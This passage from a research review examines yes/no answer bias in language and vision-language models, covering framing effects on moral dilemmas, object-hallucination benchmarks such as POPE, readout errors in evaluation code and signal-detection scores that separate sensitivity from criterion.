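This requires a measure of the lean that doesn't use yes or no. Huang asked the models to rate how acceptable each action was, on a scale of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, using 24 combinations of scale, wording, direction and action. The model's graded stance, θ, is its average rating, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. It was fairly stable. Within a configuration, ratings of the same dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent forms. For the median configuration, random variation between repeats of an identical question accounted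 for only 9.8% of the variance between forms.

The fitted curve is

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first parameter, m, is the model's susceptibility to the framing. It acts as though the wording had shifted the model's stance by m in one direction or the other. The second, s, measures decisiveness. A model with a small s switches abruptly from rejecting to endorsing as θ passes zero, and one with a large s changes over gradually.

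With invented values of m = −0.10 and s = 0.15, an evenly balanced dilemma (θ = 0) gives p₊ = 0.34 and p₋ = 0.66, a pull of −0.32. When the model clearly favours the action (θ = 0.6), p₊ is 0.97 and p₋ is 0.99, and the pull is only about −0.03. The susceptibility is the same in both cases, but it has a large effect on the answer only when the model is nearly undecided.

Huang tested the fit by using it to predict Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas, and recorded the predictions before decoding any of the new yes/no answers. The predicted word term was −0.44 and the observed one −0.49; for position, they were −0.37 and −0.32. These close averages are weaker support than they look, because predictions for single dilemmas correlated only slightly with the results (0.20 for word and 0.39 for position), so some errors had cancelled out in the averages. For position, reusing the average from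 the original dilemmas would have been more accurate than the fit.

### What requested reasoning changed

Reasoning reduced the lean towards "no" in most of the Claude models that had one. With 8,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning, the yes-first pull went from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.74 to −0.42 in Haiku 4.5. In Opus 5, it went from −0.32 to −0.04 at maximum effort. Luna's verdict pull roughly halved at high effort. But GPT-5.4 mini, which had no lean in the yes/no format without reasoning, leaned towards "yes" by +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort.

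Models do not always reason when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of trials and Sonnet 5 used none in 99.1%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. Sonnet 4.6's pull was −0.29 at low effort and −0.21 with the 8,000-token budget, close to the −0.27 without reasoning, but these results are weak evidence about whether reasoning helps because the model did so little of it. At maximum effort, it typically used 656 tokens and the pull was −0.18. That figure covers only 31% of the planned sets of matched questions, because the program that read the answers rejected replies with "yes" or "no" in bold with a full stop. A more lenient reading of the replies did not change the direction of the result.

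The two-parameter fit describes the change in Haiku 4.5 more exactly. Reasoning cut the model's susceptibility by 59%, but s fell by about as much. The pull on an evenly balanced dilemma depends on the ratio m/s, which went from −1.11 to −1.21, so the model was as easily swayed on such dilemmas as before. The average pull shrank because fewer dilemmas were close enough to balanced for it to matter.

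### Checking against free-text answers

Huang also asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, instead of answering yes or no or picking a letter. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read each reply and recorded the course of action chosen, if any. The 23,035 replies came from 21 of the 23 configurations, with Haiku 4.5 left out.

The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies, and both found a definite choice in 97.5% of them. All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had chosen an action, not which action it had chosen. Swapping the order of the options shown to a judge changed none of 2,257 verdicts, so the judges did not show the sensitivity to option order that the study was measuring in other models.

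Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so Huang graded 120 of the harder cases without seeing their verdicts. The human grades matched one judge every time and the other 98.8% of the time on which action a reply had chosen. They matched only 87.9% and 78.3% of the time on whether the reply had made a choice. A truthfulness test that has to distinguish a hedged answer from an abstention would face the same difficulty.

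Within each configuration, Huang compared the free-text choices with the graded ratings, dilemma by dilemma. The median correlation was 0.87. The correlation with z, the stance from the balanced yes/no questions, was also 0.87. The dilemmas therefore rank in much the same order in all three formats once the yes/no wording is balanced. But a constant shift in the free-text choices would not change these correlations, so they don't rule out a bias in that format.

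### Whether the results carry over to factual questions

Because moral dilemmas have no answer key, Huang can show that a model contradicts itself when the wording changes, but not which of the two answers is wrong. The dilemmas are also contested by design, so many of them are the kind of question on which wording has the most effect.

Despite the million-odd trials, each interval rests on at most 18 dilemmas. Huang's simulations suggest that the nominal 95% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time on average, and only 63% of the time in the worst case. This casts doubt on the small effects, but not on the largest ones (the interval for Sonnet 4.5's pull runs from −0.98 to −0.80). Results can also go out of date while a model's name stays the same. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's preference for a position fell by about half, while its yes-first pull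 stayed at −0.273.

Other research also shows that small changes in labels can matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements, and argued that earlier conclusions about those judgements do not hold. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied order, labels and framing in a task of judging which set of items is closer. Llama 3.1 chose the first response 58% of the time overall, but 99% of the time under one combination of labels and wording. Asking for a justification reduced the preference for the first response in GPT-4 but increased it in GPT-3, so a prompt that works well for one model may not work well for another.

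No published test appears to vary word, position and verdict independently on questions with factually correct answers. Braun varied "agree" and "disagree" but kept the order of the answers fixed. Without such controls, a lean towards one answer can distort scores. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, many models leaned towards "yes" or "maybe" on medical research questions, which raised their scores because "yes" was the correct answer to a disproportionate number of them. Newer models leaned less towards "yes" and scored lower as a result.

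A factual version of Huang's design would be easy to build. A tester could ask "Is lead heavier than water?" and "Is lead lighter than water?", list the answer options in both orders, and repeat the questions with letters in place of yes and no. Let p₊ be the probability of a correct answer when the truth is yes, and p₋ the same when the truth is no. Then z is the hit rate (p₊) minus the false-alarm rate (1 − p₋), and b is their sum minus one. If the two-parameter fit also holds for facts, with the model's confidence in place of its moral stance, the pull toward yes or no should be weak on facts the model knows well and strong on facts it is unsure about. Adding easy questions to a test would then lower the measured bias even if the model stayed the same.

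## Yes-bias in tests for objects that are not in the image

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can describe a photograph or answer questions about it. They sometimes mention objects that the photograph does not show, an error known as object hallucination. Since 2023, researchers have often tested for it with yes/no questions, and some of the first models they tested answered yes to almost every question.

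### From captions to yes/no questions

The older approach was to have a model write a caption and then check whether the objects it mentioned were really in the image. Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the usual measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), in 2018. It has two versions:

- CHAIR-I = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIR-S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

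Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that both versions depend heavily on the wording of the request. They asked five models for a "short caption" of each image and then for a "brief description":

| Model | CHAIR-I, short caption | CHAIR-I, brief description | Average length, short caption | Average length, brief description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
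| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8% | 30.2% | 35.8 | 98.5 |
| LLaVA | 10.5% | 18.8% | 64.3 | 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1% | 18.2% | 11.6 | 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7% | 9.2% | 24.7 | 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.6% | 2.5% | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The two requests mean much the same thing, but mPLUG-Owl's score doubled, and LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT swapped places. Caption length is probably part of the reason. CHAIR-S in particular tends to rise with length, because a longer caption has more chances to include at least one wrong object. MiniGPT-4's CHAIR-S rose from 9.5% to 31.5% when its captions were almost five times as long. CHAIR also needs a program to pick out the objects from free text, and the program's rules can miss or misread some of them.

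Li and colleagues therefore replaced the caption with a closed question, "Is there a ... in the image?" Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 images from MSCOCO, a collection in which people have marked 80 kinds of object. For each image, it asks about three objects that are present and three that are absent. There are three ways of choosing the absent objects, which give three sets, or splits, of 3,000 questions:

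- Random: any objects that the image lacks.
- Popular: the objects that are most common in the whole collection but missing from this image.
- Adversarial: the missing objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the image, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

The popular and adversarial splits target mistakes that models had already made in captions. In four of the five models, 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in the collection.

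Li and colleagues argued that POPE is more stable than CHAIR, but their comparison is weak evidence of how stable POPE would be for a model whose answers depend on the image. When they reworded the POPE question in four ways, LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, while its CHAIR-I ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% over four caption requests. But LLaVA answered yes to at least 95% of the questions in every split, so its F1 had to stay close to the 66.7% that a program would get by always answering yes.

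They also checked whether the yes/no answers agreed with the models' own captions. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 and mentioned five of them. InstructBLIP answered yes for all 664 objects that it had mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 answered yes for 961 of its 1,034.

This shows that the answers are consistent, but a model can consistently repeat the same mistake. *VisER* (2026) asked models POPE-style questions about objects from their own captions, half of them real and half hallucinated. The answers were 67.8% accurate, with an F1 of 54.8% for spotting the hallucinated objects. These figures imply that the model confirmed about 97% of the real objects and 61% of the hallucinated ones.

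### Yes-rates in 2023 and since

These were the first POPE results:

| Model | Accuracy, random | F1, random | Yes-rate, random | Accuracy, adversarial | F1, adversarial | Yes-rate, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3% | 68.1% | 96.2% | 50.7% | 66.8% | 98.7% |
| LLaVA | 54.4% | 68.7% | 95.4% | 50.8% | 67.0% | 99.1% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
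| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8% | 78.9% | 54.8% | 66.6% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 89.3% | 55.2% | 74.4% | 78.5% | 69.0% |

Li and colleagues chose F1 as the main measure. mPLUG-Owl's F1 score on the random split looks mediocre, but the model answered yes to 96% of the questions, and its accuracy was barely better than chance.

InstructBLIP's yes-bias depended on which absent objects it was asked about. Its hit rate was about the same in both splits (94% and 93%), but its false-alarm rate, calculated from the same results, rose from 16% on random objects to 45% on adversarial ones, which would have suited the scene.

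Newer models rarely say yes to everything. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) tested 17 open models, including versions of InternVL2.5, Ovis2, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma. Averaged over the three splits, accuracy ranged from 87% to 91% and yes-rates from 40% to 58%. Twelve of the 17 said yes to fewer than half the questions. *To See or To Please* (2026) found accuracies of 79.5% to 88.5% for nine models and concluded that POPE was saturated, meaning scores were too close to the top of the scale to separate good models.

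Models that score high on POPE can still report seeing objects that are not in the image. *DASH* (2025) assembled 1,341 harder images that lack the object in question. Models that correctly answered no for 96% of absent objects on POPE did so for only 49% of these images. Most of this work covers open models, so it does not show how the strongest commercial models of late 2026 would score.

### Wrong labels

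Whether a model says yes too often also depends on the answer key. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 POPE images and agree on new labels. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. Where "yes" was wrong, the original annotators had often mislabeled a similar object, such as a scooter as a motorcycle, or a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Where "no" was wrong, they had missed people in the background or a strip of carrot in coleslaw.

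Because of these errors, a model that identified every object correctly would score at most about 94.5% on the original labels, even with credit for every ambiguous item. Most of the errors are objects that POPE wrongly lists as present, which favours models that say yes easily. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous items, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth by F1. Three of the five best models on the corrected labels had ranked between 12th and 14th on the original ones, and all three had originally said yes less than 44% of the time.

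After the correction, most of the models appear biased toward yes rather than no. On the original labels, yes is the right answer to 50% of the questions, and 12 of the 17 models answered yes less often than that. On the corrected set, yes is right for about 43% of the questions, and 11 of the 17 answered yes more often than that. Most of the apparent no-biases were small enough for the label errors to account for them.

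*Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had already corrected some POPE labels, such as a plate marked as a bowl, and removed items that even people could not settle. Automatic labels cannot simply replace human ones. When Li and colleagues rebuilt the adversarial split with labels from an image-segmentation program, MiniGPT-4's yes-rate fell from 67% to 52%, while InstructBLIP's rose from 69% to 84%.

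### One-sided training data

The most common explanation for the early yes-bias is the data used in visual instruction tuning, a training stage in which a model learns from images paired with requests and good replies. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, found that most models had learned only from "positive" instructions, which concern things that the image shows. Such a model sees no examples of rejecting a question's premise, so it could learn to always accept it.

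To test this, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 400,000 instructions, some positive and some negative. The negative ones mentioned absent objects, gave real objects the wrong attributes or got names and facts wrong. They then varied the mix of positive and negative examples in training and asked the resulting models yes/no questions:

- Training on positive examples alone gave less than 10% accuracy on the negative questions.
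- With two positive examples for each negative one, accuracy was 95% on positive questions and between 50% and 60% on negative ones.
- With equal numbers, it was 92% on positive questions and between 80% and 90% on negative ones.
- Training on negative examples alone gave over 90% accuracy on negative questions but only 10% on positive ones.

The mix of training examples can therefore push a model almost all the way from "yes" to "no", so one-sided data is a plausible cause of the original bias. But a balanced mix did not remove the bias everywhere. After training on the new instructions, mPLUG-Owl had 65% accuracy and an F1 of 73% on POPE's adversarial split, which implies that it still said "yes" to about 80% of the questions.

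Later training experiments also shifted models' bias, in both directions. In *VaPR* (2025), versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL leaned towards yes on NaturalBench, a set of questions about closely matched images, but leaned towards no after further training on preferences between answers. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026), training LLaVA-1.5-7B with near-miss wrong examples raised its yes-rate on adversarial POPE questions from 43% to 62%. Training on the answers alone, without the extra terms that contrast right and wrong examples, raised it to 59%. Including wrong examples in training is therefore not enough to make a model more willing to say no.

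### Attributes and captions

If models had simply learned to agree with any question about an image, they should say yes too often whatever the question is about. Pham and Schott (2024), in *H-POPE*, tested this by adding questions about colour, material and shape to POPE's questions about objects. Half of the attributes they asked about were correct. With randomly chosen wrong answers, the yes-rates were:

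| Model | Questions about objects | Questions about attributes |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 93% | 45% |
| LLaVA | 62% | 51% |
| InstructBLIP | 55% | 37% |

Across the four ways of choosing wrong answers, yes-rates ranged from 55% to 93% for objects and from 34% to 51% for attributes. Even mPLUG-Owl, which said yes to nearly every object, said no more often than yes to attributes. The hardest wrong attributes came from other objects in the same image, such as "green" for a road sign near a green tree. All three models still said yes to fewer than half of those questions.

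Some of these "no" answers may come from the wording. In one of Pham and Schott's examples, the answer key lists a fence as both iron and metal. The model said the fence was not iron because it was made of metal. It had roughly recognised the material but treated "iron" and "metal" as mutually exclusive. A test that counts this answer as an error measures how the model handles overlapping categories as well as what it recognises in the image.

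Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, found an even wider spread within a single model. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Question set | What it asks about | Yes is correct | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Mostly recognising artworks, landmarks, films and scenes | 50% | 42% |
| POPE | Objects, all three splits | 50% | 53% |
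| BEAF | Objects, some of which have been edited out | 34% | 45% |
| NaturalBench | The same caption with two similar images | 50% | 86% |
| HallusionBench | Illusions, text in images and reasoning | 42% | 90% |
| SugarCrepe | Two similar captions with the same image | 50% | 92% |
| Winoground | Captions that differ only in word order | 50% | 95% |

The model tended to answer "no" on MME and answered "yes" to nearly everything on Winoground. Chan and colleagues suggest that it relies on a coarse impression of the image and defaults to "yes" when the question depends on a detail. This explanation fits their own results but not those of Pham and Schott, whose attribute questions also depend on details and got too many "no" answers.

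Chan and colleagues consider the training-data explanation tentative and look for a cause in how the model processes its input. A model's attention weights determine how much it draws on each part of the input, and much of the attention often goes to the text before the image, a lot of which carries little meaning. They moved this attention to the image and the question in the last eight of the model's 32 layers. On Winoground, the yes-rate fell from 95% to 75%, and the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 7% to 20%. On MME, where the model already said yes too rarely, the yes-rate fell from 42% to 29% and accuracy dropped from 79% to 73%. The change made "no" more likely on every set, including those where the model already said "no" too often. This result could also fit the training-data explanation, since a model learns where to direct its attention during training.

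### Objects behind a black patch

POPE asks about objects that are in an image and different objects that are not, so a model can do fairly well by knowing which objects tend to appear together. Some of POPE's creators later helped make POPEv2, which changes the image and keeps the question the same (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*). The team took 500 images from the MSCOCO training set, which developers widely use to train these models, and covered one object in each with a black patch. They then asked whether that object was in the image, both with and without the patch. This gave 1,000 questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes".

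Ten of the 11 models tested leaned towards yes. LLaVA-1.5-7B said yes to 95% of the visible objects and to 51% of the covered ones. Larger models did not do consistently better. In the Qwen2-VL family, the version with 2 billion parameters wrongly said yes to 6% of the covered objects, the 7-billion version to 22% and the 72-billion version to 36%.

Answers about objects hidden by a patch are harder to interpret than answers about randomly chosen objects. A black rectangle at the end of a dog's lead suggests that a dog is behind it, and a person might say so if asked. Li, Zhou and colleagues had human annotators confirm that the objects were no longer visible, so "no" is the correct answer under the test's rules. But a "yes" could reflect either a reasonable guess about what the patch hides or a habit of agreeing.

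To find where the model goes wrong, they also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect a dog from the internal activity of LLaVA-1.5-7B. On 177 images in which a patch covered the dog, a probe reading the last layer before the output was right 94.9% of the time, but the model's own yes/no answers were right only 80.8%. They concluded that the bias lies mainly in the output layer, which turns internal activity into scores for words.

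In signal detection terms, the model may have had the evidence but had too low a threshold for saying yes. Retraining only the output layer reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's false alarms on POPEv2 from 51% to 16%, but also lowered its hit rate from 95% to about 82%. Both results fit a bias in the last step. However, the probe experiment covered only one kind of object in one model, and a probe trained only to detect dogs has an easier task than a model that must answer any question.

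### How a reply becomes a yes or a no

All of these yes-rates depend on the readout, the rule that turns a model's output into a recorded answer. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, tried to reproduce a published result and got an F1 of 82.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split. Three papers they wanted to compare it with had reported 73.5%, 79.3% and 81.0% for the same unmodified model. They found a readout in the evaluation code that could change F1 by itself.

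At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Under greedy decoding, it writes the token with the highest logit. An evaluator can read the resulting text or instead compare the logits for "yes" and "no" at the first position of the answer.

The second method requires knowing which vocabulary entries to compare. LLaVA-1.5 has four entries for each word, because capital letters and leading spaces make a difference. Its prompt ends with a label that opens the model's turn, so the answer begins partway through a line, and the model writes it with a space in front. Jayakumar and Thilak recorded the first token for all 9,000 POPE questions:

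| Token | Number in the vocabulary | Times written |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 3582 | 0 |
| "Yes" | 8241 | 0 |
| space + "yes" | 4874 | 0 |
| space + "Yes" | 3869 | 3,893 |
| "no" | 1217 | 0 |
| "No" | 3782 | 0 |
| space + "no" | 694 | 0 |
| space + "No" | 1939 | 5,107 |

The two-token rule in the code compared the logits of entries 3582 and 1217, which are lower-case "yes" and "no" without a space, and recorded a yes whenever the first was higher. The model never wrote either of these tokens. Jayakumar and Thilak replaced the rule with an eight-token rule, which compares the highest logit among the four forms of "yes" with the highest among the four forms of "no". Apart from exact ties, the new rule always matches the word that the model writes.

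The two rules gave these results for the same outputs:

| Split | Rule | F1 | Precision | Recall | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Two-token | 76.1% | 63.1% | 95.9% | 76.0% |
| Adversarial | Eight-token | 82.2% | 86.6% | 78.3% | 45.2% |
| Popular | Two-token | 79.6% | 68.0% | 96.1% | 70.7% |
| Popular | Eight-token | 85.0% | 91.4% | 79.4% | 43.4% |
| Random | Two-token | 84.0% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 64.4% |
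| Random | Eight-token | 87.1% | 96.5% | 79.4% | 41.1% |

The model seems to have a strong yes-bias with the two-token rule, but with the eight-token rule it has a slight no-bias, at least by POPE's original labels.

The counts for the adversarial split show where the difference comes from. The model wrote "Yes" 1,356 times, and both rules recorded every one of those answers correctly. It wrote "No" 1,644 times, and the two-token rule recorded 924 of those as yes. In 660 of the 924 cases, the object was absent, so a correct rejection became a false alarm. In the other 264, the object was present, so a miss became a hit:

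| Rule | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-token | 1,174 | 326 | 182 | 1,318 |
| Two-token | 1,438 | 62 | 842 | 658 |

F1 under the eight-token rule is 2 × 1,174 / (2 × 1,174 + 182 + 326), or 82.2%. Under the two-token rule, it is 2 × 1,438 / (2 × 1,438 + 842 + 62), or 76.1%. The false alarms lowered F1, but the false hits offset much of that effect, so F1 fell by only 6 points, while accuracy fell by 13 points, from 83.1% to 69.9%.

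The two-token rule misread "No" as yes for 81% of these answers when the object was present and 50% when it was absent. The two unused logits therefore seem to carry some information about how close the model was to saying yes. On the random split, where absent objects are easier to rule out, the rule misread 31% of these answers when the object was absent. Subtracting a fixed amount can't correct an old score, because the size of the error depends on the questions.

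### The same readouts on other models

Jayakumar and Thilak then applied four readouts to four more models. Two of the readouts reused LLaVA-1.5's token numbers, a third looked up the right numbers in each model's own vocabulary, and the fourth searched the written reply for the first "yes" or "no". These are the F1 scores on the adversarial split:

| Model | LLaVA-1.5's two tokens | LLaVA-1.5's eight tokens | Model's own tokens | Text search |
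|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 66.7% | 0.0% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 70.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 66.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-LLaMA2-7B | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.7% | 0.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

The Mistral and Qwen models have different vocabularies from LLaVA-1.5, so its token numbers for yes and no don't match theirs. With the eight-token list, the comparison never produced a correct yes, so F1 was zero. With the two-token list, it produced yes almost every time, so F1 was 66.7%, the score of a program that always says yes. An evaluator would probably notice a score of zero, but might mistake 66.7% for the result of a weak model.

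Jayakumar and Thilak's program searched up to six tokens of InstructBLIP's reply for the answer, but it picked up a word from the wrong place because the decoded text did not begin with the answer. This gave an F1 of 66.7% on all three splits, whereas reading the answers from the model's logits gave between 82% and 88%.

Studies differ in how they search the text of replies for an answer. In the *VisER* comparison, an object counts as present only if the reply starts with an affirmative word, so an evasive reply counts as a no. *ESC* (2026) describes a multi-stage search that first checks whether the reply opens with "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues acknowledged in the original POPE paper that a model may answer without using either word. Such replies can be rare. Pham and Schott could not extract an answer from 58 to 417 of about 92,000 replies, depending on the model.

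Jayakumar and Thilak prefer the first-token method with the model's own tokens, because it does not depend on how a program handles the text. They prove that, ties aside, it gives the same answer as reading the first token, as long as that token is one of the listed forms of yes or no. If a reply instead opens with "The image shows", comparing the logits still produces a yes or a no, even if the model goes on to say something else or declines to answer. When a model reasons before it answers, the first token is not an answer, so an evaluator has to read the text or find where the final answer begins.

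Even with a correct readout, the yes-rate can depend on the prompt. Jayakumar and Thilak ran LLaVA-1.6-Mistral on 500 adversarial questions with two prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds each question. The model said yes to 54.6% of the questions with LLaVA-1.5's template and to 41.4% with its own. The template changed the model's actual answers, but F1 hardly changed (87.2% and 86.2%) because precision rose as recall fell.

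### What the audit leaves open

Published results differ on whether the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B has a yes-bias on POPE, even where nothing suggests a faulty readout. On the popular split, its yes-rate is 43% in Jayakumar and Thilak's corrected results, 52% in Chan and colleagues' study and 54% from the counts in *CAST* (2026). On the adversarial split, Jayakumar and Thilak found 45% and Chan and colleagues found 58%. The differences could come from the prompt, the decoding method, the model's numerical precision or the readout.

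Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that propose ways to reduce hallucination and report results for this model. The unmodified model's F1 scores on the adversarial split ranged from 73.5% to 82.1%. The claimed improvements ranged from 0.7 to 10.8 points, and five of the six were smaller than the 6.1-point difference from the readout alone. None of the papers specifies which readout it used. A paper's comparison can still be informative if it used the same readout before and after changing the model. The two-token error would not have affected results taken from the written text.

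To fit LLaVA-1.5 on a laptop graphics card, Jayakumar and Thilak stored its weights in four bits each, which can slightly change a model's answers. They don't know whether the 6.1-point gap would be the same at higher precision, so they did not use their 82.2% to recalculate anyone else's improvement. They also recorded only which of the two unused logits was higher, not the values, so they cannot tell how close those comparisons were. To find out how much of the published improvements is real, someone would have to rerun each method with the same readout and precision and save the token the model writes for every question.

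## Scores and corrections that separate bias from knowledge

Once a tester has recorded every answer correctly, four counts summarize the results of a yes/no test: hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Some scores calculated from these counts mix a model's ability to tell true statements from false ones with its tendency to say yes, while others measure only one of the two.

### Scores based on the yes-rate

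Bhatt and Ivanova's bias score and the "prediction balance offset" that Li, Zhou and colleagues report for POPEv2 both rescale the yes-rate. If Y is the yes-rate, the bias score is 2Y − 1 and the offset is 100Y − 50.

These scores are designed for tests in which half the statements are true. On a test with 80% true statements, a model that answers every question correctly has a bias score of 0.6 and an offset of +30. Even when half the statements are true, the scores don't measure knowledge, because a model that answers every question correctly and one that flips a coin both score zero.

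### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Balanced accuracy is the average of a program's accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones. If H is the hit rate and FA is the false-alarm rate, balanced accuracy is (H + 1 − FA) / 2. A program that always gives the same answer scores 50%, whatever the share of true statements. When half the statements are true, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

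The Matthews correlation is the correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 (every answer wrong) through 0 (no relationship between the answers and the truth) to +1 (every answer right). For a program that always says yes, the formula divides zero by zero, and evaluators usually record a score of 0.

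Neither score shows which way a model leans. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* from When2Call, a test of whether a model knows when to use a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

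The Matthews correlation and F1 also change with the share of true statements. Take a model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%:

| Share of statements that are true | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 51% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 84% | 84% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 84% | 90% | 0.49 |

An unbalanced test can also make a change in bias look like learning. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) discusses this problem for a model that decides which damaged buildings to tag red, meaning unsafe to occupy. If most buildings in the test deserve a red tag, a model that becomes more likely to tag any building red can gain recall, accuracy and F1 without getting better at recognising unsafe buildings.

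### Scoring questions in pairs

Another approach pairs each question with its opposite, such as "Is lead heavier than water?" and "Is lead lighter than water?", and gives credit only when a model answers both correctly. A program that always says yes scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

MME, a benchmark for vision-language models, asks two questions about each image, one with the correct answer yes and the other no. The score for each task is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so the maximum is 200. A program that always says yes scores 50, because it gets half the questions right but never both for the same image.

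HallusionBench includes several questions about each image and repeats some of them with an altered version of the image. It has one score for single questions, one for images on which every answer is right, and one for questions answered correctly on every version of the image. *CAST* reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 46%, 21% and 11% on these.

Paired scoring removes the reward for a constant answer, but it can hide knowledge. Suppose a model says yes to both questions about lead but assigns "yes" a much higher probability on the "heavier" question. It can tell the statements apart but says yes too readily, so it scores zero, the same as a model that ignores the difference. Dong and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing the model's preference for "yes" over "no" on the two questions.

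### Deriving sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates knowledge from bias with a simple model of how answers arise. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard version for a memory test, and the same model applies directly to true and false statements.

Each statement produces some amount of evidence that it is true. This amount follows a bell curve centred on d′/2 for true statements and −d′/2 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the two centres, d′, is the sensitivity. The model answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold c, the criterion.

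Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then

H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

The function z reverses Φ, turning a share back into a position on the curve. For example, z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Applying it to both equations gives

z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c.

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c. Therefore

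d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2.

A negative c means that the model is biased toward answering yes. When c is zero, balanced accuracy is Φ(d′/2). *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), in which models judge whether two photographs show the same animal, lists the equivalent balanced accuracies as 69% for a d′ of 1, 84% for a d′ of 2 and 93% for a d′ of 3.

The following table applies the equations to five imaginary models on a test in which half the items are true. All have a d′ of 2, so they are equally good at telling true from false, but their thresholds differ. The last column assumes that errors on the two questions in a pair are independent.

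| c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Yes-rate | Accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation | Both in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 78.9% | 0.54 | 48.9% |
| −0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 62.1% | 81.2% | 83.3% | 0.64 | 64.5% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.68 | 70.8% |
| +0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 37.9% | 81.2% | 78.7% | 0.64 | 64.5% |
| +1.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 26.1% | 73.9% | 65.7% | 0.54 | 48.9% |

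Every score for knowledge falls as the threshold moves away from the middle, although the models know the same amount.

The yes-rate can make the model with the looser threshold for saying yes look less biased. On POPEv2, which covers objects with a black patch, Qwen2-VL-7B has a smaller prediction balance offset than InternVL2-8B (+9.2 against +10.3). But the hit and false-alarm rates that Li, Zhou and colleagues report give Qwen a c of −0.50 and InternVL one of −0.33, so Qwen has the looser threshold. Because Qwen also has a higher d′ (2.54 against 1.39), fewer questions are borderline for it, and the threshold changes fewer of its answers.

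*FearCaut-Qwen* also reports β, an alternative to c. β is the probability of the evidence at the threshold if the statement is true, divided by its probability if the statement is false. Under the equal-variance model, β equals e raised to the power d′ × c, so it adds no information beyond d′ and c.

### Problems with extreme rates and mixed questions

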